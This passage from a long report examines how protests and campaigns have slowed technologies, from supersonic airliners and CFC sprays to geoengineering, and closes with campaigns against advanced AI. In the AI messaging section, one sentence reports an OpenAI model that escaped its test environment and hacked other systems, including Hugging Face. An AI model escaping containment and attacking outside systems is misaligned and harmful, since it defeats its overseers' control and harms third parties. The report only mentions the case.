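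Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts used a narrower test in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listing technologies that seemed economically valuable but were advancing or spreading much more slowly than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace offers the entries as guesses and does not separate the influence of campaigners from that of regulators and ethics committees. A follow-up, *We can prevent progress*, responds to the objection that drug regulators only want safe medicines and that slowness is a side effect by arguing that the same arrangement would be sufficient for AI.

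AI Impacts then tried to investigate such cases properly in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people or organisations that could have gained substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It gives opponents a large part in the first two, but attributes the lack of vaccine trials to ethics boards. Because the project collects only technologies that somebody held back, it cannot show how often opposition fails.

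Charlie Harrison studied the effect of protest directly, using six technologies: geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, chlorofluorocarbons and GM crops. Harrison chose them because they had met public protest or advocacy and resembled AI both in who was pushing them, such as large firms and rival states, and in why people objected. After two to five hours of research on each, Harrison estimated how much protest had raised the chance of a particular outcome. The lowest estimate was 1–10 percentage points, for the stricter international rules on chlorofluorocarbons from 1990, and the highest was 40–70 points, for British emissions policies of 2019. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

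Readers objected to the arithmetic. Harrison had first taken 100 per cent and subtracted the chance that the restraint would have come about without protest. But protest does not make an outcome certain, even if the outcome then happens. Say a project had a 40 per cent chance of cancellation without protest and a 55 per cent chance with it. The original formula credits protest with 60 percentage points, when the real effect is

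55% − 40% = 15 percentage points.

Harrison accepted this and changed the definition. The old formula gives the most that protest could have contributed. Another reader mistook the published ranges for pairs of probabilities, with protest and then without it, and could not see why the first number was always lower. Even with the right definition, both probabilities are one person's judgement of something that happened once.

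The same reasoning applies to the seven campaigns below, two of which were among Harrison's cases. Harrison set aside the American supersonic airliner because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest.

### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom, across a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic route. President John F. Kennedy committed the American government to developing a supersonic airliner in 1963. The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested booms on Oklahoma City, eight a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

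The main campaigner was William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how he and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. It grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings, sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, drew maps of the "bang zones" and compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies.

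In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 204 to delete the project's funding, according to LCV's *SST I*, part of an environmental group's scorecard. The vote would have gone the other way if seven members had changed sides. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money (Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*). In May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against an attempt to revive the aircraft, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*.

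Poor economics are the best rival explanation. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found no economic justification for the project. Boeing's design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target. In 1969, a panel of experts appointed by President Richard Nixon told him to stop the project. Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only their state airlines bought it.

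But the boom was also an economic problem. The FAA had based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land, and in 1969 Nixon's government promised there would be none. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, calls the boom the key to the opponents' victory. The opponents had made a weak business case weaker, much as objectors did with some American reactors. The aircraft would probably have sold badly, and they probably ended it only a few years early, so they were only partly responsible for its abandonment.

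Their effect on flight over land is clearer. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, and Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff more credit for this than anyone else. On 2 July 2026 the agency proposed to end the 53-year ban, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). The proposed rule, FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would allow such flights if the boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure on the ground. Under Kennedy's proposal, people were expected to accept 1 pound, nine times as much. Airlines could therefore fly at supersonic speed over land again, but not with the noise that Shurcliff's members had objected to. An executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027, and Congress is considering its own bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes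 New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

### Spray cans

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to push deodorant and hairspray out of cans, cool refrigerators and make foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, publicised the warning and petitioned the American government to ban CFC sprays. Many shoppers switched to pumps and roll-ons. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban the same month. The federal government banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978.

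The aerosol industry stopped using CFCs but kept selling spray cans. The best alternative to protest as an explanation is the science combined with the price of the substitutes. Hydrocarbon gases such as butane were flammable but cheaper than CFCs, so some companies might have switched after the first bad headlines without any campaign. Harrison puts the effect of protest on the American and other early national bans at only 5 to 25 percentage points. That seems reasonable, since the scientists themselves did much of the campaigning.

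The American ban did not cover the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents, where they had no equally cheap substitute in the 1970s. Growth in these uses brought world CFC production back to roughly its 1974 level by the mid-1980s. Governments did not agree to cut all the main uses until the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A consumer campaign by Friends of the Earth then helped persuade British spray makers to support regulation. The treaty has banned almost all CFC production worldwide since 2010. Scientists traced a burst of illegal production to eastern China in the 2010s, but CFC sprays have not come back.

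### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, and volunteers in St Louis began gathering children's milk teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. In November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, led tens of thousands of women in protests across the country.

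The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 under an informal moratorium. The moratorium ended after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 is still in force. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The United States carried out more than half of all its tests after the treaty, most of them underground.

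On the scale of outcomes, this counts as relocation, because testing moved underground. The move mattered for health, since underground tests released far less fallout, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons. The main rival explanation is that the governments acted for their own reasons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers, both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and both could already test underground. However, Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner later gave Pauling, Women Strike for Peace and the campaign group SANE most of the credit for moving the president towards a treaty. Wiesner favoured the treaty himself, but as an insider he had little reason to share the credit with protesters. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since.

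### Police face recognition

Face recognition software compares a picture of a person with a database of known faces. Opponents in the United States worked mainly through city councils, which control local police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, also tested Amazon's system on photographs of members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using the software, and Oakland, Boston and others followed. In June 2020 IBM left the business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling their systems to American police.

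Those corporate decisions came within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, which is the best rival explanation for them. The city bans had begun a year earlier, so Floyd's death cannot explain how the campaign started, though it probably helped it spread. The companies' withdrawal also changed less than it seemed to, because specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

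Several of the rules did not last. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, during a rise in murders, it allowed it again for violent crimes. Virginia also replaced a near-total ban on local police use with conditions in 2022. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Police in San Francisco and Austin got round bans that were still in force by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, the *Washington Post* reported in 2024.

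The campaign against face recognition has achieved stricter conditions in some places and only a delay in others. Since February 2025 the European Union has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except in cases such as searches for missing people and terrorist threats. British police have been sending out more vans with live face recognition cameras.

### Dimming sunlight

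Particles high in the atmosphere would reflect some sunlight back into space and cool the Earth. A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. Before that, the team wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to demand that the team cancel the flight. They objected to the technology's risks and argued that it might become an excuse for not cutting emissions. The project's advisory committee recommended a halt the following month. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without flying the balloon.

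The timing makes it very likely that the letter stopped the Swedish flight. Harrison puts the effect of protest at 30 to 60 percentage points, the highest of the geoengineering cases. The letter's role in the final cancellation is less certain, since that came three years later and the lead scientist said he wanted to pursue other research. The role of protest is also uncertain in the case of SPICE, a British balloon experiment cancelled in 2012. Its principal scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application, and Harrison puts the effect of protest at only 10 to 30 points.

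Abandoning the experiment has not stopped the technology. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released small amounts of sulphur from balloons and sells "cooling credits". Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025, and a British government agency has funded plans for small outdoor experiments. The opponents stopped a university experiment that had a public advisory committee, and the companies still working on the technology have less reason to respond to a letter from the Saami Council.

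### Smart meters and 5G masts

Smart meters send readings of a household's electricity use to the utility, often by radio. From 2010, Californians worried about radiation, privacy and bills blocked installation trucks and persuaded several county and town councils to declare moratoriums. The state regulated the utility, so the councils had no authority over it, and installation continued. In 2012 the state regulator let customers of the main utility keep an old meter if they paid $75 and then $10 a month. Most American households now have a smart meter.

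Dutch opponents of smart meters did better because the upper house of parliament could block the legislation. In 2009 it refused to make the meters compulsory over privacy concerns, and the government rewrote the law so that people could decline one. Most households accepted one anyway. In both places, opposition led to a stricter condition on deployment but had little effect on how many meters were installed.

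Opponents of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, had even less effect. In the spring of 2020, a false theory linking 5G to covid-19 led people in Britain to set fire to dozens of masts, many of which did not carry 5G. The operators repaired them. That July, the British government ordered operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei for national security reasons, and estimated that its restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years. The government therefore delayed the network far more than the arsonists did. In the United States, a 1996 law already prevented local governments from rejecting masts over radio emissions that met federal limits.

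The successful campaigns had expert allies whom officials took seriously, which opponents of meters and masts mostly lacked. Physicists opposed sonic booms, chemists warned about CFCs, and tests of face recognition produced errors that anyone could understand. But health agencies found no established harm from masts or meters that kept to exposure limits. The successful campaigns also reached Congress, a city council or a university committee with the power to stop the technology. The Californian councils wanted to stop smart meters but lacked the legal power.

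### Three proposed rules

Writers on these cases often suggest that opposition works better when it starts early, that a cheap substitute helps opponents, and that a technology without strong buyers is easiest to defeat. The table applies each idea to the seven campaigns. A "strong buyer" is an organisation with money or authority that wants the technology enough to fight for it. A substitute counts only if it would satisfy that buyer.

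| Campaign | Stage when opposition grew | Cheap substitute | Strong buyer | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American supersonic airliner | Before a prototype flew | Ordinary jets | No | Abandonment |
| CFC sprays | Widespread use | Other gases, pumps | No | Abandonment |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | After many tests | Underground tests | Yes | Relocation |
| Police face recognition | Early use | None | Yes | Stricter conditions, some reversed |
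| Harvard experiment | Before the first flight | Laboratory work, in part | No | Abandonment |
| Smart meters | During installation | None | Yes | Stricter conditions |
| 5G masts | During installation | None | Yes | No lasting effect |

Of the factors compared here, timing is the worst predictor of the results. The supersonic airliner, the Harvard experiment and the countries that prevented a first nuclear reactor fit the rule that early opposition works better. But when the bans began, CFC sprays had been on sale for decades and American police were already adopting face recognition. Sunk cost explains more than timing. A spray maker could change the gas and keep the factory, while the owner of a half-built reactor could do little else with it. Early opposition also seems more effective than it is, because many new projects fail without any opposition.

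The evidence on substitutes is better, mainly because of CFCs. Sprays and refrigerators involved the same chemistry, scientists and country, yet the 1978 ban covered only sprays, where CFCs were cheap to replace. GM potatoes and GM soya in the United States show a similar contrast. But a substitute can also let the buyer carry on with what opponents disliked. Moving nuclear tests underground greatly helped people who feared fallout but did very little for those who wanted fewer bombs.

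The rule about buyers fits all seven cases. The three abandoned technologies had no strong buyer, and the four with one survived in some form. The rule also fits threshing machines and Tesco's GM ingredients. But seven hand-picked cases prove little, and it is easy to call a buyer weak after it has given in. A technology that few people want may also fail without opposition, so the campaigns that won most completely may have made the least difference.

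Geoengineering shows that a technology can be valuable without having a strong buyer. AI Impacts estimates its potential value at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But those gains would be spread across the whole world, and no airline, utility or police force stood to lose a share of them when Harvard gave up its geoengineering experiment.

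## Experiments and surveys on protest tactics

The campaigns against sonic booms, spray cans and smart meters used different tactics, but they also had different opponents and began at different stages, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a tactic. Researchers can isolate that effect with experiments. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to read about one kind of protest or another, then ask everyone the same questions. In a natural experiment, the assignment depends on something outside anyone's control, usually the weather, and researchers compare what happened in real places afterwards. But both methods nearly always measure opinions, donations or votes, and hardly ever what anyone built or stopped building.

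### What extreme protest costs

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. Participants read about a movement that protested either moderately or in an extreme way, for instance by blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protests were extreme. In five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views.

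Feinberg and colleagues trace the loss of support to identification, meaning how much people see the protesters as like themselves. Participants thought the extreme actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement and so supported it less. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, however, self-identified activists were willing to use such tactics because they thought these would win people over.

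The dilemma in the title is that the same actions also bring publicity. James Ozden, who founded the British protest research group Social Change Lab, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments leave out this benefit because they show every participant a protest. Outside the laboratory, far more people hear about a blockade than about a march.

British press coverage supports the point about publicity. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted newspaper articles about Just Stop Oil, a small group that blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. The group got considerably more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 it overshadowed a London march by Extinction Rebellion that drew at least a hundred times as many people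 as Just Stop Oil's largest protest.

But publicity helps only if the people it reaches end up more favourable than if they had seen no protest. Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 2% of them, a gain of 20,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 20 million and wins over 0.5% gains 100,000, but if it puts off 0.5% instead, it loses 100,000.

Radical climate protests seem to reduce support mainly for the protesters, not for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but made people more concerned about climate change than moderate ones did. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* reports that concern rose in Germany after real protests, with no significant sign of a backlash from the confrontational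 ones. Berglund and colleagues likewise found that Just Stop Oil had not turned the British public against climate policy.

These results may not carry over to a new technology. Most people had opinions about climate change long before activists threw soup at paintings, so they could dislike the protesters without changing their minds about the problem. When a technology is unfamiliar, people may know the case against it mainly through the protesters, so disliking them could do more to change opinions of the technology.

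### Radical groups and their moderate allies

If a group using extreme tactics loses support, other groups in the same movement might also lose support, or they might gain it by looking reasonable in comparison. Researchers call the first result a negative radical flank effect and the second a positive one.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the larger one, participants read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others read that its members damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

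| Average rating of the moderate group, out of 100 | Other group peaceful | Other group violent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to sign its petition or attend its event | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderate group gained about four points of support without changing anything it did. In the other experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points but lowered support for the group using them by 0.95 points on the same kind of scale, about four times as much.

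Simpson and colleagues also varied the radical group's demands. Some participants read that Climate Action Today wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, while others read that it wanted to end all fossil-fuel use within one year. The difference in demands had no measurable effect on support for the moderate group, although the radical group's stone-throwing did make the moderate group look more reasonable.

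The design favoured a positive effect, as its authors acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. A movement's opponents also usually try to persuade people that the groups are the same, and nobody did so in the experiment. Other experiments have not found the effect consistently. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. In a British dispute over sustainable food at a university, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In an American campaign against fracking, it lowered support for the radicals instead.

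Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied real groups in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and to support it more. According to the team's summary, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, chance alone would rarely produce links this strong (p = 0.004 for support and 0.007 for identification).

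However, people were not randomly assigned to hear about the motorway protests, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, and the team thinks news coverage of it largely explains why support for climate policies also rose. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard about both the summit and the protests, which could explain some of their warmth towards Friends of the Earth.

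Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, followed a similar pair of German groups for longer. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which organises authorised demonstrations. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future. Comments also became more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but less favourable in right-leaning ones. The benefit disappeared over longer periods. A moderate group can therefore expect a small and probably brief gain from a more radical group in the same movement, mostly among people already inclined to agree with it.

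### Rain on rally days

Places with larger protests may cast more votes for the protesters' cause only because more people there already supported it. To separate the effect of protest from existing support, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, much as Caprettini and Voth used clay soil. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies across the country that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. The date was fixed in advance, so organisers could not choose a day with good weather.

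Rain roughly halved attendance. Madestam and colleagues compared counties where it rained with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. The two sets had voted alike in 2008. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republican votes as a share of the population were 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Since dry weather had added 0.082 points to the share of the population at the rallies, each extra protester went with

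1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 13 extra Republican votes.

The published estimate is 12.6, with a statistical margin from about 4 to 21. An effect that large is plausible only because the rallies set off political activity that kept growing. Dry counties later had more local organisers, and their rallies a year later were about twice as large. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies worked mainly by bringing people together, rather than by telling politicians what voters already thought.

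To check that rain affected the election only by keeping people home from the protests, they repeated the calculation with rain on hundreds of other April days between 1980 and 2008, and none produced as large a cumulative effect. A similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did less well on this kind of check. According to *Do protests work?*, a review of five such natural experiments, rain in six of nine periods before those protests also appeared to predict the vote, so the wet counties may have differed from the dry ones in some way other than protest.

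The reviewer, who has donated to the campaign group PauseAI US, puts the chance that protests work "in certain contexts" at 90 per cent. That seems fair, but the contexts are narrow, since all five studies looked at large, nationwide American protests, most of them for causes that already had millions of supporters. The reviewer also combined the Tea Party result with one on the Women's March of 2017, then added two hypothetical studies that found no effect, to allow for unpublished research. This roughly halved the estimated effect, which was then no longer statistically significant.

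### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

To test whether violence changes the effect of protest, Omar Wasow (2020) compared presidential votes from 1964 to 1972 in American counties with and without Black-led protests within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, peaceful protest nearby was associated with a vote share about 1.6 percentage points higher for the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights. Violent protest, meaning events with injuries or property damage, was associated with a Democratic share 2.2 to 5.4 points lower.

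Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, nearly all within a week, and fewer where it rained. Based on these differences in rainfall, Wasow estimated that nearby violence reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote that November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain earlier or later in April had no such effect on the vote. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of 10,000 simulated elections without the violence. The simulation assumes that every vote Humphrey regained would have come from Nixon, although a third candidate, George Wallace, was competing for many of the same voters.

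Wasow attributes the difference to news coverage. Front-page stories focused on civil rights after peaceful protests and on riots after violent ones, and public concern shifted with the coverage. The finding on violent protest is more secure than the one on peaceful protest, which doesn't rely on random variation, so peaceful protesters may have chosen places that were already moving towards the Democrats.

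The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying Wasow's result to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had found that a riot in Los Angeles moved local voters towards some education ballot measures. Violence can evidently push voters towards concessions, as it seems to have done in England in 1831, but Wasow's result suggests that a national movement should not count on this if it needs the votes of frightened bystanders.

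### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they asked about different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement that used the extreme tactic, while Simpson and colleagues focused mainly on a more moderate group. Both teams found that extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them. A campaign could lose members and donors to a more moderate group while support for their shared demand stayed the same.

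Violence may well explain why Wasow found damage to the cause while studies of Just Stop Oil did not. But it doesn't explain all the results, since blocking a road hurts nobody directly and still reduced support for movements in the experiments. Most of those experiments used invented groups or unfamiliar actions, so they measured first reactions. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that annoyance may fade as people get used to a group, in which case surveys of real campaigns would give more favorable results for disruption than laboratory studies do.

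The public's existing awareness and support also matter. Climate protests in Germany raised concern most before the public was widely aware of the problem. In 2023, Social Change Lab surveyed 120 researchers who study social movements. About seven in ten thought disruptive tactics were effective for a well-known and popular cause, such as action on climate change, but only about three in ten thought so for a well-known but less popular one, such as opposition to abortion. The German and survey findings could both hold if protest informs people early on and later puts pressure on politicians who already know that the public agrees. However, the survey records expert opinion, and the experts were relying on much the same mixed evidence.

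### Messages and polls about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested protest tactics against AI, for instance by comparing reactions to a march and a blockade of a company's offices. Researchers have tested messages instead. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans information presenting AI's effect on the environment as good or bad. The positive version reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Messages can therefore change opinion on AI rules, and AI companies can use them too.

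The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The message should then cover the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and only then future catastrophe. This order appealed to all four groups. But dial tests only record how people feel while listening, so they can't show whether people still agree a week later, and focus groups are too small to represent the public.

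Polls show broad support for slowing AI down. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64 per cent of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible, according to figures collected by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 1,741 voters it polled in February 2026 preferred rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations.

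Several of these sponsors wanted the answer they got, but a Fox News poll in December 2025 also found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. The larger problem is that none of these figures shows how many people would change their vote over AI, or would still want a pause if it meant giving up a tool they use every day. The parties had not divided over AI by early 2026 either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue.

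Because such large majorities already agree with them, AI protesters have fewer people to persuade than to move to action. Just Stop Oil was in a similar position. According to Berglund and colleagues, it did little to raise awareness of climate change, which was already very high, but it made oil and gas licences a subject that politicians had to address.

### How far a shift in opinion has to travel

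The Tea Party study followed the effects of protest further into politics than most studies did. It found these differences between places where the rally day was dry and places where it rained.

| Step | Difference where it stayed dry |
| --- | --- |
| Attendance at the rally | About double |
| People who strongly supported the movement 18 months later | 5.7 percentage points more |
| Republican share of the 2010 vote, by congressional district | 1.9 percentage points more |
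| Representative's conservative voting score in 2010, out of 100 | 3.2 to 4.3 points more |

The score covers 24 votes a year, so each vote is worth about 4 points. Doubling the size of a rally changed, at most, about one of a representative's votes that year. The study did not measure whether any law passed or failed as a result, and a law on a technology would affect its deployment only if it changed what companies do.

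A shift of this size can change the outcome only when the decision is close. Moving 1.9 per cent of voters to the other side changes the gap by 3.8 points. That would have opened Austria's reactor at Zwentendorf, which voters rejected by less than one point. It would make no difference to a government with a safe majority, or to a technology that nobody puts to a vote.

According to *Do protests work?*, Social Change Lab has medium confidence, based on its own review of the research, that protest can shift public opinion by up to 10 per cent. It has low confidence that protest can influence policy, because the evidence is mixed. Berglund and colleagues cite studies of the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in which protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. This matches the joint-effect model that Kolb applied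 to nuclear power.

Just Stop Oil chose a demand that a British government could meet directly, by declining to issue new oil and gas licences. Labour promised to do so before winning the 2024 election, and in March 2025 the group announced that it had achieved its aim and would end its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues credit the group with drawing attention to the licences, a weaker claim than that it caused the decision. The consequences for its members are easier to establish, since in July 2024 a court sent five of them to prison for four to five years.

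One natural experiment measured physical outcomes as well as attitudes. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) compared places by their weather on 22 April 1970, when Americans held the first Earth Day demonstrations. Where the weather had been unusually bad, people were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later, the air contained more carbon monoxide, and more babies were born with abnormalities. The pollution evidence is weak, since carbon monoxide was the only one of five pollutants with a clear effect. The evidence on birth defects is much stronger, but nobody has traced which rules or factories linked the weather that day to babies' health in the 1980s.

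Some movements also changed how a technology was deployed without winning over the public. Wiltshire farmers gave up their threshing machines partly because they feared for their barns, and Tesco dropped GM ingredients when only a quarter of shoppers objected to them. A survey experiment in 1830 would probably have found that burning hayricks made labourers less popular with the hayricks' owners, but it would not have measured the effect on the use of threshing machines.

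## What campaigns against AI have changed so far

Organised opposition to advanced AI grew rapidly in 2023, and companies have kept releasing more capable models every year since. No known campaign has stopped a company from training one. Campaigners have had some influence on how film studios may use AI and have stopped or delayed dozens of data centres, where companies train and run AI models.

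### Letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

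The letter got much attention and some political response. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote in April that they shared some of the concerns in the letter, and the final Act included rules for general-purpose models. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter, so politicians already had a reason to take an interest.

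The letter did not lead to a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter on the same occasion. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, more likely because OpenAI's competitors were still catching up than because developers were complying with the letter.

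The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would have no set end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Companies did not change course, but a bill in Congress included the same demand eleven months later.

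On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a statement criticising Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when a company has most reason to care about its reputation. It is less than three weeks old, and there is no evidence yet that it has changed Anthropic's plans.

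### Promises to pause

The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping a promise. In September 2023 the company published a policy under which it would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits, but each company would set its own limits.

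Companies made these promises in response to worries that campaigners shared, and campaigners could then hold them to what they had promised. But a company can rewrite its own policy whenever keeping it becomes expensive. The biologists' rules of 1976, by contrast, were backed by the National Institutes of Health, which could cut off the grants of a laboratory that broke them.

### Protest and lobbying

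PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe. Its volunteers hold legal demonstrations and write to politicians. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on its safety tests until April. PauseAI protested the delay outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter about it in August. The protest came too late to have prompted the report, but it may have made another delay more embarrassing for Google.

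Stop AI, a much smaller Californian group, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested them. The group got its widest coverage in November 2025, when a defence investigator in one of the resulting trials served Altman with a subpoena on stage. Its protests have led to no known change in law or company policy.

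ControlAI, based in London, mostly briefs legislators one at a time rather than holding street protests. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a large political response for a small organisation, but Britain has not banned superintelligence, and backbenchers risk little by signing a statement.

### Bargaining over AI at work

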